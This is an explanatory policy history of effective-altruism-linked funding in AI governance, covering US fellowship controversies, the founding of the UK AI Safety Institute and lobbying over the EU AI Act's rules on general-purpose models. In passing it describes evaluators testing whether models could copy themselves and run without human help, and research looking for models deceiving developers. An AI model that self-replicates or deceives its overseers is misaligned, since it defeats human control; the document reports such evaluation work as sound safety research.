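Partisan versions of the story appeared almost as soon as Politico published it. The Daily Caller News Foundation described Open Philanthropy as "left-wing billionaire-backed" and portrayed the fellowships as a left-wing campaign against the technology industry, although two of the senators with fellows were Republicans. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) instead treated the fellowships as part of the industry's lobbying against regulation.

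The first version became more common after Trump returned to office. In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture" strategy, meaning that it was using fear to obtain rules that suited it. Opponents of regulation had also set up Leading the Future, a super PAC, or committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Its backers include Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. The PAC's leaders spoke of "a vast force" trying to slow AI and promised to be the counterforce, according to Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight*. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator behind the state's RAISE Act, and an affiliated committee spent $118,350 against his campaign for Congress in one week.

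Leading the Future raised $125 million in 2025, according to Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First, which aimed to raise at least $50 million to support candidates from both parties. The two sides appear to share at least one donor. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the defence software company Palantir, gave to Leading the Future, and the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund has supported Horizon.

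In 2026 the conservative Bull Moose Project's *The $43 Billion Machine* combined the fellowships, Anthropic and Democratic fundraising into a single accusation. The figure in the title combines $5.9 billion that the report says EA donors and people connected to Anthropic have given with $37.8 billion that it says they have pledged. Buzzetti claimed in *Bull Moose Project Releases New Report* that the $5.9 billion had gone "totally in support of Democrats and left-wing causes". His claim contradicts the report, which puts political donations at $611 million, about a tenth of that amount.

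Most of the rest appears to be the $3.9 billion in grants that the report attributes to Coefficient Giving, many of which pay for global health and animal welfare. According to The Next Web, Coefficient Giving expects to give away $2 billion in 2026, about half of it to health charities recommended by GiveWell. Even InfluenceWatch, a site run by a conservative research group, says Open Philanthropy's recipients tend to be nonpartisan.

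The report's summary says that 99.8% of the $611 million in political money went to Democrats, but the press release applies that percentage only to donations by Anthropic's founders, directors and employees. The larger group of donors includes Sam Bankman-Fried, who said after FTX collapsed that he had secretly given about as much to Republicans as to Democrats. It also includes Reid Hoffman and Reed Hastings, major Democratic donors whose politics can be explained without effective altruism. The report makes a stronger case about Moskovitz himself, who it says gave $135 million to Democrats and nothing to Republicans. That is about 3% of the combined total of his political donations and Coefficient Giving's grants.

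The *New York Post* spread the figures further. Pixel Envy called its article deceptive and noted that it quoted the head of Build American AI, a group affiliated with Leading the Future, without explaining who funded the group. The Bull Moose Project also shares an address and financial connections with an institute overseen by Trump's former chief of staff. These ties are a reason to check the project's figures, and the donors it criticises deserve the same scrutiny.

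It charges that Coefficient Giving's money had "embedded EA-aligned personnel" in Senate offices and federal departments through fellowships. The placements are real, but there is little evidence that the fellows share one outlook. More fellows went to Republican offices than to Democratic ones, which is evidence against a plan to fill Washington with Democrats.

Neither Cruz's letters nor the later attacks appear to have led to a published finding or a new rule on outside funding for fellows. In the summer of 2026 Horizon was recruiting for the following year, and a notice posted by Rutgers University listed the White House and the renamed Department of War among Horizon's past placements.

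## EA-linked advisers and the UK's AI Safety Institute

In April 2023, the British government committed £100 million to a taskforce on foundation models, the general-purpose AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT. By November the taskforce had become the AI Safety Institute, which tests the most powerful models for dangerous abilities. Taxpayers funded the institute, but it needed expertise from a small research field that effective altruist donors had supported for years, and people from that field became its advisers, partners and staff.

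### How a growth policy became a safety policy

The taskforce began mainly as an economic measure. In a press release of 24 April, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, the UK government promised "sovereign" British capabilities, economic growth and better public services. Ministers planned to spend the money on infrastructure and on buying AI for public services. They valued safety largely because it would persuade businesses and the public to use the technology. Their model was the Vaccine Taskforce, which had bought Britain's Covid vaccines quickly because its chair, a venture capitalist, had unusual freedom to make decisions.

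Alarm about AI grew within weeks. In May Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and hundreds of scientists and executives signed a public warning about the risk of extinction from AI. When Sunak announced in June that Britain would host a global summit on AI, policymakers were "in a state of panic", according to ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023).

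On 18 June the government named Ian Hogarth as the taskforce's chair and made safety research before the summit a key focus. Hogarth had founded the concert-listings company Songkick and the venture capital fund Plural, and since 2018 he had co-written an annual review of progress in AI. That April he had argued in the *Financial Times* for slowing the race to "God-like AI". His official biography lists no post at an EA organisation, though his view of AI's dangers was close to Open Philanthropy's. According to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, he agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that built foundation models or safety tools for them.

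He inherited almost no technical staff. Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his PhD to join in April, was the only frontier AI researcher among the about 1,500 civil servants at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) announced its new name, an advisory board, its first research partners and a growing team in its first progress report on 7 September.

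### The advisory board

Three of the board's seven initial members were security officials: Anne Keast-Butler, the director of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ; Matt Collins, a deputy national security adviser; and Alex van Someren, the chief scientific adviser for national security. Another member, Helen Stokes-Lampard, was a family doctor who chaired the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges. Official accounts of their roles mention no tie to effective altruism.

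They also don't mention one for Matt Clifford, the board's vice-chair, who probably had more influence on the whole project than any other adviser. He had co-founded Entrepreneur First, which helps people start technology companies, and he chaired a government agency for ambitious research. He had advised Sunak on the taskforce since April, before it had a chair, and then became one of the prime minister's two representatives for the summit.

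Paul Christiano had the clearest tie. He had led OpenAI's work on aligning language models (making them behave as people intend) and had been a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy. He then co-founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a California nonprofit. Open Philanthropy gave ARC $265,000 in March 2022, and Good Ventures' *Alignment Research Center* (2022) lists another $1.25 million over two years, starting that November.

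Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, is a less clear case. Open Philanthropy gave his Montreal institute $2.4 million for safety research in 2017. But he was already one of the field's most eminent people, and any government that wanted a famous scientist who took catastrophic risk seriously would have had him near the top of its list.

### The research partners and their donors

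ARC's evaluation team, ARC Evals, was one of the taskforce's first four full partners. It had tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic before release to see whether they could copy themselves to other computers and keep running without human help. The team later became METR, which now works with RAND. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023) recommended $3,247,000 for the team in the first half of 2023, though the fund warned that some of the grants might not go ahead. Most of the fund's money comes from Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder. In August the Longtermism Fund (2023), which pools donations for reducing catastrophic risks, announced $220,000 for the team's work on AI governance.

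The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) in San Francisco, which had organised the extinction warning, agreed to help the taskforce work with the wider scientific community. It relied more on Open Philanthropy, which gave it $5,160,000 in November 2022, according to Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety* (2022). Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety* (2023) lists another $4,025,729 the following April. CAIS had therefore received about $9.2 million before it became the taskforce's partner. A month afterwards, Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety Exit Grant October 2023* (2023) announced a final $1,866,559, enough to run CAIS for about a year. Ending its support then would have been odd if Open Philanthropy had been directing a campaign to influence the British government, because CAIS would have been one of the campaign's most visible participants.

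The other two full partners were less connected to these donors. Heidy Khlaaf, who led the cybersecurity company Trail of Bits' work with the taskforce, later joined the AI Now Institute, which has sharply criticized the focus on catastrophe. The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that develops ways for the public to influence technology, lent its two founders to the taskforce to help design tests of AI's effects on society.

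The taskforce also worked with Redwood Research, a safety laboratory that Open Philanthropy had funded, and with Jeff Alstott and Christopher Mouton of RAND. While Alstott was advising the British that autumn, he and his colleagues were reportedly also helping the White House with its executive order. In October the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) added Apollo Research, which looks for signs that models deceive their users or developers. Open Philanthropy had supported Apollo since June and later gave it another $2,178,700, according to Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research General Support*.

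The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), one of two British organisations with looser roles, began at Oxford University. It studies AI policy and trains people to work on it. Open Philanthropy lists ten grants to GovAI from 2020 to February 2025, totalling about $13 million. According to Good Ventures' *Centre for the Governance of AI* (2023), they include $3 million from May 2023, an amount Open Philanthropy revised the following year. GovAI was not among the taskforce's announced partners, but Jade Leung, who helped found GovAI, left OpenAI to join the taskforce in October 2023. She became the institute's chief technology officer and, in 2025, the prime minister's AI adviser.

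The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a London think tank on extreme risks, advises the government and helps place experts in it. By June 2022 it had received more than $2.8 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $100,000 from another EA fund. Its head of AI policy, Jess Whittlestone, attended the first day of the summit. Open Philanthropy awarded CLTR £4 million over three years in August 2024, according to its *The Centre for Long-Term Resilience* (2024), so that grant could not have influenced the government's actions in 2023.

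### Politico's investigation and the case against it

Laurie Clarke's *How Silicon Valley Doomers are Shaping Rishi Sunak's AI Plans*, published in Politico in September 2023, linked the government's new interest in extinction risk from AI to advisers and organisations with ties to effective altruism. Critics feared that this interest would distract ministers from harms AI was already causing. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* later cited the article in arguing that talk of existential risk had often drawn attention away from enforcing existing laws.

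The list of partners gives this some support. By the end of October the taskforce had 11 partners, and at least five of them (ARC Evals, CAIS, RAND, Redwood and Apollo) had received money from EA-aligned donors. EA-funded organisations make up a far smaller share of AI research as a whole. In September the taskforce also named five previous employers of its researchers, three of which Open Philanthropy had funded.

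Part of the explanation is that in 2023 very few groups could advise a government on whether a model could escape human control, and donors worried about catastrophe had funded most of them. This does not fully answer Clarke, because the critics she cited objected to making loss of control such a priority.

Pay probably also affected who joined. Hogarth wrote that the taskforce could not compete with companies on compensation, "but we can compete on mission". People who take a large pay cut to work on the dangers of AI are likely to be unusually worried about them, so the taskforce could have ended up with many EA-linked researchers even if nobody had favoured them.

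The government's best reply to the charge of neglecting present harms was that its evaluators planned to study bias, discrimination, privacy and manipulation as well as weapons and loss of control. In October the taskforce recruited Rumman Chowdhury, who had led Twitter's team on machine-learning ethics, to help develop the research on present harms. She later left, and Hogarth (2024) announced in *AI Safety Institute* that Chowdhury and the institute would find other ways of collaborating, partly so that she could continue with other projects. David Krueger, a Cambridge alignment researcher who had helped to set up the taskforce, left at the same time. Chris Summerfield, a cognitive neuroscientist at Oxford, took over the research on social effects.

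Yann LeCun of Meta, a prominent sceptic about extinction risk from AI, also welcomed the institute because he hoped it would bring hard data to a field "rife with wild speculations". His support suggests that testing appealed to people who disagreed about what the tests would find. In GovAI's report on 2023, its director, Ben Garfinkel, wrote that the organisation had been preparing for the present moment for years. GovAI could have prepared for that moment without doing much to bring it about, so his statement doesn't confirm Clarke's story, though a critic could read it that way.

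### Bletchley and the new institute

The summit took place on 1 and 2 November at Bletchley Park. Before it opened, the government published a paper on AI's risks that included previously classified information. On the first day, the taskforce's researchers gave ten-minute demonstrations on misuse, harm to society, loss of human control and unpredictable progress.

Governments including those of the United States and China signed the Bletchley Declaration, which recognised that AI "poses significant risks". They also agreed to a scientific report on those risks, with Bengio as chair and the new institute as its secretariat. CLTR's *Reflections on the AI summit and fringe events* called it "no small accomplishment" to bring American and Chinese officials onto the same stage. CLTR had an interest in the summit's success, but the praise is fair. Richard Danzig had recommended this sort of contact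 between rivals.

The promise that mattered most to the institute came from nine companies, which agreed to work with governments on testing their next models before and after release. Hogarth wrote that by February 2024 the institute had begun testing leading companies' models before their public release. But British law did not require companies to give the institute this kind of access, and in April Politico reported that several leading companies still had not done so.

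Sunak announced the institute on 26 October, a week before the summit, and Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, presented its plans to Parliament. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) states that its mission is to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. It would evaluate models, do research and share information. It would not regulate companies, declare any model safe or take responsibility for a decision to release one. The institute developed from a taskforce that ministers had set up seven months earlier, largely to spread the use of AI. *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* (Markson, 2023) reports that the taskforce's original aims of finding uses for AI in public services and strengthening British industry stayed with the department. The institute studied only the dangers of AI.

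The institute tracked its researchers' combined years of experience with frontier AI. The total rose from 3 in June 2023 to 50 in September and 150 in October, then grew more slowly to 168 by January 2024. This is a crude measure of ability, since ten people with a year each count the same as one person with ten, but the early increase was real. By February 2024 the institute had 23 technical researchers.

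### Why the government acted

ChatGPT was the main reason ministers became interested. Donelan called its release "a Sputnik moment for humanity", after the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957. The release explains the timing of the £100 million well, but it doesn't explain why the taskforce turned from adoption to safety. Ministers first responded to ChatGPT with a plan to spread the technology.

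Sunak's ambitions explain more of the turn to AI safety. Britain had Google DeepMind and strong universities, but it could not match American or Chinese spending on building AI. It could still lead on safety, and a summit let Sunak present the country as a convener of the American and Chinese governments and AI companies. That could have appealed to a prime minister with no interest in effective altruism.

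The companies made the plan workable by promising the taskforce early or priority access to their models in June 2023, before it had a proper research team. Their executives were also among the people warning that AI could cause human extinction, and a warning from the head of a leading AI company probably influenced Downing Street more than the same warning from a nonprofit. The companies also stood to gain from a government that tested their products without regulating them.

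The civil service then built the institute at unusual speed. Ollie Ilott, who moved from Sunak's private office to run the taskforce, had led the Cabinet Office's Covid strategy team in the first year of the pandemic. Other officials arranged computing power, including access to Isambard-AI, a new supercomputer at Bristol.

The government would probably have set up some kind of AI body in 2023 without any EA-funded research. The grants are more likely to have affected what that body did. They had paid for people who could turn a general fear of losing control of AI into specific tests, and those people were available when Hogarth had about four months to prepare for a summit. GovAI and CLTR may also have made ministers more willing to take the fear seriously, but that is much harder to show than the role of ARC Evals, which had a method the government wanted to use.

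### How the British case differs from the American ones

The British government funded the AI Safety Institute itself, whereas in the American cases donors paid for think tank research and fellows' salaries. The institute's initial £100 million, about $125 million at the time, was more than twice CSET's launch grant. Philanthropic donors had contributed earlier and less directly, by supporting the research and careers that the government then drew on.

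Responsibility was clearer because the taskforce was part of a government department, whose ministers answered to Parliament and whose spending the Treasury controlled. Voters could at least find out who had appointed Hogarth and what he had agreed to sell, whereas RAND's part in drafting Biden's order became public only through a reporter. Some concerns about influence remained, since the founders of the Collective Intelligence Project came on loan and several partners still depended on private donors, but no donor could close the institute by withdrawing a grant.

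State funding and ownership also meant that ministers could change what the institute worked on, a risk that American think tanks did not face in the same way.

### From safety to security

On 14 February 2025, Peter Kyle, the technology secretary in the Labour government elected the previous year, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He said it would concentrate on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech. Three days earlier, at the Paris summit, the American vice president had dismissed worries about safety. The change made the institute easier to defend in Washington. It also dropped part of the work that the government had cited in 2023 as evidence that it cared about present harms, which gave Clarke's critics more reason to complain.

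The institute continued to research social effects. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues from the institute and Oxford, found that AI could persuade people more effectively than debate champions.

The institute has kept growing, and in 2025 it had about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. That December it published its first public analysis of trends, based on tests of over 30 models since November 2023, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). Digital Watch's *UK report quantifies rapid advances in frontier AI capabilities* reported that models had completed under 9% of apprentice-level cyber tasks in 2023 and about 50% in 2025, and that some had finished tasks that normally require an expert with ten years' experience. Such results are useful to people who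 have no interest in the far future, which is one reason the institute survived a change of government.

Until Parliament passes an AI law, the institute needs developers' consent to test their models, and developers can release a model whatever the tests find. Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models, but the government's *Artificial intelligence update* of 7 September 2026 listed no bill on frontier AI. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI law and a single regulator.

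## Advocacy on general-purpose AI in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce the risks those models create, whereas Britain left safety testing voluntary. Two nonprofits worried about catastrophe, the Future of Life Institute and The Future Society, lobbied for the Act's rules on general-purpose AI (GPAI), its term for models that can perform a wide range of tasks. Both joined the EU's lobbying register, and the Future of Life Institute published the amendments it wanted.

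### The gap in the 2021 draft

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the Act in April 2021. The Act then needed the agreement of the European Parliament and the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate. They agreed on a text in December 2023, and the law entered into force in August 2024, according to Stanford CRFM's *Foundation Models under the EU AI Act* (2024).

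The Commission's draft regulated AI according to its use. It banned a few practices, such as social scoring, and set strict requirements for "high-risk" uses such as hiring, policing and border control. Most other AI faced few or no new obligations. A model like GPT-3 did not fit this scheme, because its developer did not decide what customers would do with it. A company that built a hiring tool on GPT-3 would have had to meet the high-risk requirements on training data, although only OpenAI knew how it had trained the model.

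The Commission knowingly left general-purpose AI undefined. *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (Schyns, 2023), a report for the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, published extracts from Council minutes showing that the Commission had seen no need for a definition "as only high-risk use is regulated".

In November 2021, a year before ChatGPT was released, Slovenia, which then chaired the Council, drafted an article on general-purpose systems, mainly to establish that selling one would not by itself bring a developer under the Act. An EA Forum post, discussed in *How do they define general purpose AI systems?*, described this to longtermists as the most important change to the draft. A commenter doubted that it was any more relevant to aligning advanced AI than the rules on narrower systems were. France took over the chair in January 2022 and proposed duties for developers that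 were lighter than those for high-risk systems, with developers checking their own compliance. Some governments welcomed the idea, while others wanted general-purpose AI left out of the Act entirely.

### The advocates and their donors

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and others founded the Future of Life Institute in 2014 to reduce risks that could destroy humanity. NEWS.am, summarising a Politico report, named Elon Musk, Jaan Tallinn and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, among its backers. Open Philanthropy added about $1.2 million to Musk's money for the institute's 2015 research grants. In 2021 Buterin gave the institute cryptocurrency that Longterm Wiki values at $665.8 million, more than six times everything Open Philanthropy gave CSET. The gift's value depended on when the institute sold it, but it left the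 institute with no need of Open Philanthropy's support.

The Future of Life Institute declared spending €446,619 on EU advocacy in 2024, including staff salaries and fees to the consultancy Dentons Global Advisors, according to Longterm Wiki's *Future of Life Institute — Lobbying Spend*. It registered six lobbyists, equivalent to 3.25 full-time staff.

The Future Society, a nonprofit with its head office in Boston, had four registered lobbyists, equivalent to two full-time staff. LobbyFacts' *The Future Society* (2024), a copy of the nonprofit's entry in the EU transparency register, lists its 2023 budget as €1.99 million. Its largest contributors were DALHAP Investments (€750,000), the Silicon Valley Community Foundation (€377,000) and the Future of Life Institute (€365,000). The Laidir Foundation and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, which also funded CSET, gave smaller sums. Open Philanthropy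 is not on the list, but the Silicon Valley Community Foundation manages donor-advised funds, so the original donor of that money is unknown.

The Future of Life Institute paid about 18% of the budget of another organisation that was lobbying on the same law. Officials who heard from both could easily have thought their opinions were independent.

### The amendments of May 2022

While France was redrafting the Slovenian article, the Future of Life Institute sent policymakers its own wording. Its *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) proposed that the original developer of a general-purpose system should normally count as its provider, the company legally responsible for it. Providers would assess foreseeable misuse, keep looking for new risks, give safety information to customers and register their systems in an EU database. They would also need a notified body, an independent organisation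 authorised to check products, to assess a system before they could sell it in Europe.

The paper argues that small European firms could not afford to fix flaws in American models they had no way to inspect, a point it took from the Dutch organisation ALLAI. Its examples of harm include anti-Muslim bias and a chatbot that told someone to commit suicide. It never mentions extinction, the institute's main worry. Leaving that out was good tactics, since few politicians in 2022 would have acted on it. The argument is also sound without it, because usually only the developer can repair a model that hundreds of other products depend on.

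Google told the Commission that July that general-purpose systems "are not themselves high-risk" and that some of the requirements would be difficult or impossible to meet. Microsoft saw no need for a section on them. Both companies wanted compliance to be the responsibility of whoever used a model for a high-risk purpose. In September the American government sent the Council a paper making much the same argument. The companies were right that developers cannot foresee every use of a model, but they can still test it and document its weaknesses.

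The Council's text left the Commission to work out later, after an impact assessment, how the high-risk rules should apply to general-purpose systems, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *A new approach to regulating AI* (2022). Schyns estimated that this meant a delay of at least 18 months. Governments adopted the text on 6 December, according to the Council of the EU's *Council of EU* (2022), six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

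### Parliament's position and the companies' lobbying

In March 2023 Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, who led Parliament's work on the Act, proposed treating systems such as ChatGPT as high-risk. Axel Voss, a German conservative, objected that this would cover many activities that "are not risky at all". Members of Parliament recorded 67 meetings with lobbyists about AI that month, the most in any month that year, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023).

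Parliament settled in June on separate duties for "foundation models", a term from a Stanford paper for models that others can adapt to many tasks. Their developers would have to address reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. If a model generated text or images, its developer would also have to summarise the copyrighted material in its training data. Weatherbed reported in The Verge, citing documents obtained by *Time*, that OpenAI had asked for changes to the draft and got some of them. Corporate Europe Observatory considered the retreat from the high-risk label a success for the companies. They got much of what they wanted, but Voss's objection was also sensible, since most people use chatbots for harmless tasks.

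Technology companies had far more resources than the safety advocates. Their declared spending on EU lobbying rose from €97 million in 2021 to €113 million in 2023. The Future of Life Institute's spending of €446,619 in 2024 was about 0.4% of the companies' 2023 total. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because the companies were also lobbying on competition, privacy and online content, but they would still have spent more after any plausible correction.

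The gap between industry and civil society was smaller in meetings than in spending. Google had 28 recorded meetings on AI with members of Parliament up to January 2023, compared with 18 for the European consumer organisation BEUC and 11 for European Digital Rights. At the Commission, 84 of the 97 meetings that senior officials held on AI in 2023 were with companies and trade associations, including ten with Google. The Future Society, with its two full-time equivalents, had three calls with commissioners' staff about the Act between 6 October and 30 November. These counts omit many meetings because Council diplomats and most members of Parliament did not have to report them.

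Companies also had the resources for more detailed work. Meta sent governments a 134-page table that put its own wording beside the three institutions' texts. Microsoft asked negotiators to delete references to independent experts, so that developers could check their own models.

### France, Germany, Italy and the December agreement

By October 2023 the negotiators were considering a top tier for "very capable foundation models", with regular checks by outside experts. Parliament had adopted a version of the idea in June, and The Future Society had proposed its own tiers in September, estimating that about ten companies would fall into the highest. Microsoft also supported the idea in a paper dated four days before the plan became public, and wanted the Act to cover only the most capable models. Google wanted negotiators to reject the tier.

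In November France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models and proposed codes of conduct that would initially carry no penalties. Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act* (2023) blamed the reversal on intense lobbying by American companies, but France and Germany also had companies to protect. The French start-up Mistral had raised €105 million four weeks after its founding. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who advised Mistral, argued that the rules would in effect prohibit European language models. In Germany, Aleph Alpha had just raised $500 million. Mistral's investors included Eric Schmidt, the former chair of the American AI commission, so European and American interests partly overlapped.

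Negotiators reached agreement on 8 December. All developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, tell companies that build on a model what it can and can't do, have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of their training data. Developers who release a model openly are exempt from some of the documentation requirements.

Developers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties. They must test these models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and reduce the risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models from theft and cyberattack. The Act's definition of systemic risk covers harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole that can spread at scale (Fortune, 2025). The law presumes that a model has this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission can also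 designate a model below the threshold on its scientific advisers' recommendation, and the developer of a model above it can argue that the model does not pose systemic risk.

The threshold is a tenth of the one in Biden's executive order, which had come out five weeks earlier. In December 2023 it covered GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini, and Mistral's small models were almost certainly below it. At the assumptions used earlier for chip speed and rent, reaching it would cost

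10²⁵ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹⁰ chip-seconds, or about 6.9 million chip-hours,

which is roughly $14 million at $2 an hour. A well-funded start-up could afford that, so the European threshold would reach the leaders' challengers much sooner than the American one. But DeepSeek's V3 used only about a third of it. RAND's *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Models and GPAI Models with Systemic Risk* observed that standards for identifying dangerous models were still undeveloped on both sides of the Atlantic.

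The final law kept some of what the Future of Life Institute had asked for in 2022.

| Proposal of May 2022 | Result in the Act |
|---|---|
| The original developer is responsible | Adopted for all general-purpose models |
| Developers inform the companies that use their systems | Adopted, as documentation of capabilities and limits |
| Developers assess misuse and new risks | Adopted only for models with systemic risk |
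| Systems meet the requirements for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Only cybersecurity, and only for models with systemic risk |
| Systems meet the other high-risk requirements as far as possible | Rejected |
| Developers register systems in an EU database | Replaced by a duty to notify the Commission of models with systemic risk |
| A notified body assesses systems before sale | Rejected |

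The proposals that failed were mostly the expensive ones. The surviving proposals are hard to trace to the institute because it had borrowed much of its language. Its definition of general-purpose AI came almost word for word from Slovenia's text, and the Commission's draft already used "reasonably foreseeable misuse" for high-risk systems. The institute noted that Voss had suggested a version of its proposal to cover general-purpose AI by default, but did not say where he got the idea. In its 2024 annual report, it claimed only to have "helped shape" the law, a fair description of what can be shown.

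### Digital-rights groups wanted many of the same rules

European Digital Rights and similar groups also wanted to make developers responsible, because they were concerned about discrimination, surveillance and the power of a few large companies. Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights complained that Parliament's version covered foundation models only to a limited extent. The Future of Life Institute looked for common ground with such groups and posted its *Civil society letter GPAIS October 2022* (2022) on its website. That year, the two camps could support almost identical amendments.

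Advocates disagreed over which models mattered. A compute threshold suits people who fear the most powerful systems, but small models can also be used to reject job applicants unfairly. Corporate Europe Observatory argued that talk of existential risk helped the companies by giving them access to politicians and distracting attention from present harm. However, Google and Microsoft resisted Parliament's rules, which suggests that the focus on existential risk did not entirely suit them. In *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), AlgorithmWatch accepted that long-term risks were serious but argued that artificial general intelligence received too much attention while existing models already needed rules.

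The Brussels think tank CEPS (2024) called longtermism a flawed philosophy and expressed relief that the Act did not mention human extinction. One of the Act's introductory recitals comes close, listing models that copy themselves and problems of control among the possible systemic risks, alongside bias, disinformation and threats to democracy. Rights groups also have their own donors. The European AI & Society Fund, which pools money from foundations, commissioned *Strategic actions for philanthropy and civil society* to guide grants for work on enforcing the Act.

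### How open advocacy differs from a think tank's advice

Anyone can compare the Future of Life Institute's amendments with the final Act, but people outside government can't do the same with the drafts that RAND staff reportedly gave the White House. CSET's publications also don't show what its former staff recommended once they were in office. The Future of Life Institute also wrote to the public under its own name, as in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #19* (2022), which gave subscribers a plain account of the Council's position.

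When an organization advocates openly, officials know it wants a particular result and may discount what it tells them. CSET avoided taking positions as an institution partly to keep its access to people of both parties. The institute seems to have overcome this problem through its competence. Kai Zenner, Voss's adviser, found its staff "rather pragmatic" and said they had legal and technical expertise, though he thought they sometimes worried too much about technology.

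The difference is also partly legal. The EU register covers attempts to influence policy whether or not a bill is involved, while the American definition of lobbying mostly concerns legislation. The institute's EU advocacy was also only about 3% of its annual spending, which is within the limits on lobbying by American charities. The register is also incomplete, because since September 2021 organisations that describe themselves as non-commercial have not had to declare a lobbying budget, and The Future Society did not declare one.

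### The code of practice and the people who enforce the law

The Act left the details of its rules on general-purpose AI to a code of practice, which independent experts drafted after consulting companies, researchers and campaigners. The code is voluntary, but developers can follow it to show that they comply with the law. According to *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, an explainer on the Future of Life Institute's site artificialintelligenceact.eu, the chapters on transparency and copyright apply to every developer, while the third chapter, on safety and security, applies only to those whose models have systemic risk.

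Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* reported that Meta refused to sign the AI Code of Practice without significant changes and that Google cast doubt on its own participation. *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reported that the American government also sent the Commission a letter objecting to the code. In March 2025, lawmakers who had negotiated the Act warned that a new draft of the code made it optional to assess some risks to rights and democracy, according to Fortune.

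The Commission published the final code on 10 July 2025. Its safety chapter lists four risks that developers must always assess: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. This list is closer to the safety advocates' priorities than anything in the Act itself. Yoshua Bengio, who had advised the British taskforce, chaired one of the drafting groups, and Nitarshan Rajkumar, the taskforce's first AI researcher, was one of his deputies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the code, but Meta did not.

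Rights groups were less satisfied with what they got. In *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* (2025), Open Future wrote that the official template for training data summaries might not make companies accountable.

The Commission's AI Office enforces these rules. In *Is effective altruism's catastrophist risk agenda shaping EU AI enforcement?*, Bertuzzi (March 2026) wrote that many officials in the office's safety unit had links to effective altruism and that their concern with catastrophe was gaining influence. The British taskforce had recruited from the same small field. Such links matter more in Brussels because the AI Office, unlike the British institute, can punish companies.

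### Enforcement and the 2026 amendments

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce the GPAI rules. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Britain's institute had more than 100 technical staff the year before.

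The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information that month. Mätzler, who represents developers that had to deal with the office, dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One went to developers of some of the most advanced models and asked about safety, security and outside evaluations. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. In October the Commission was still reviewing replies, including some from Chinese companies, and Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) cautioned that a request did not mean a company had broken the law.

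Days before these powers took effect, the EU amended the Act through a law called the Digital Omnibus. The official explanation was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Business and Human Rights Centre's *EU NGOs accuse technology companies and associations of lobbying the EU* reports that Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl blamed the plan largely on lobbying by technology companies. According to SOMO's *Innovation or irrelevance*, Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than €35 million to influence EU policy in 2025.

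The amendments added a ban, effective 2 December 2026, on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. They kept the main duties of GPAI developers but postponed the high-risk rules, according to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Companies that use AI for recruitment or credit checks now have until December 2027 to comply, and makers of products such as medical devices and lifts have until August 2028. The Commission's 2021 draft had regulated high-risk uses, but most of the rules on those uses had yet to apply five years later. By then the Commission could fine developers of general-purpose models, which the draft had ignored.

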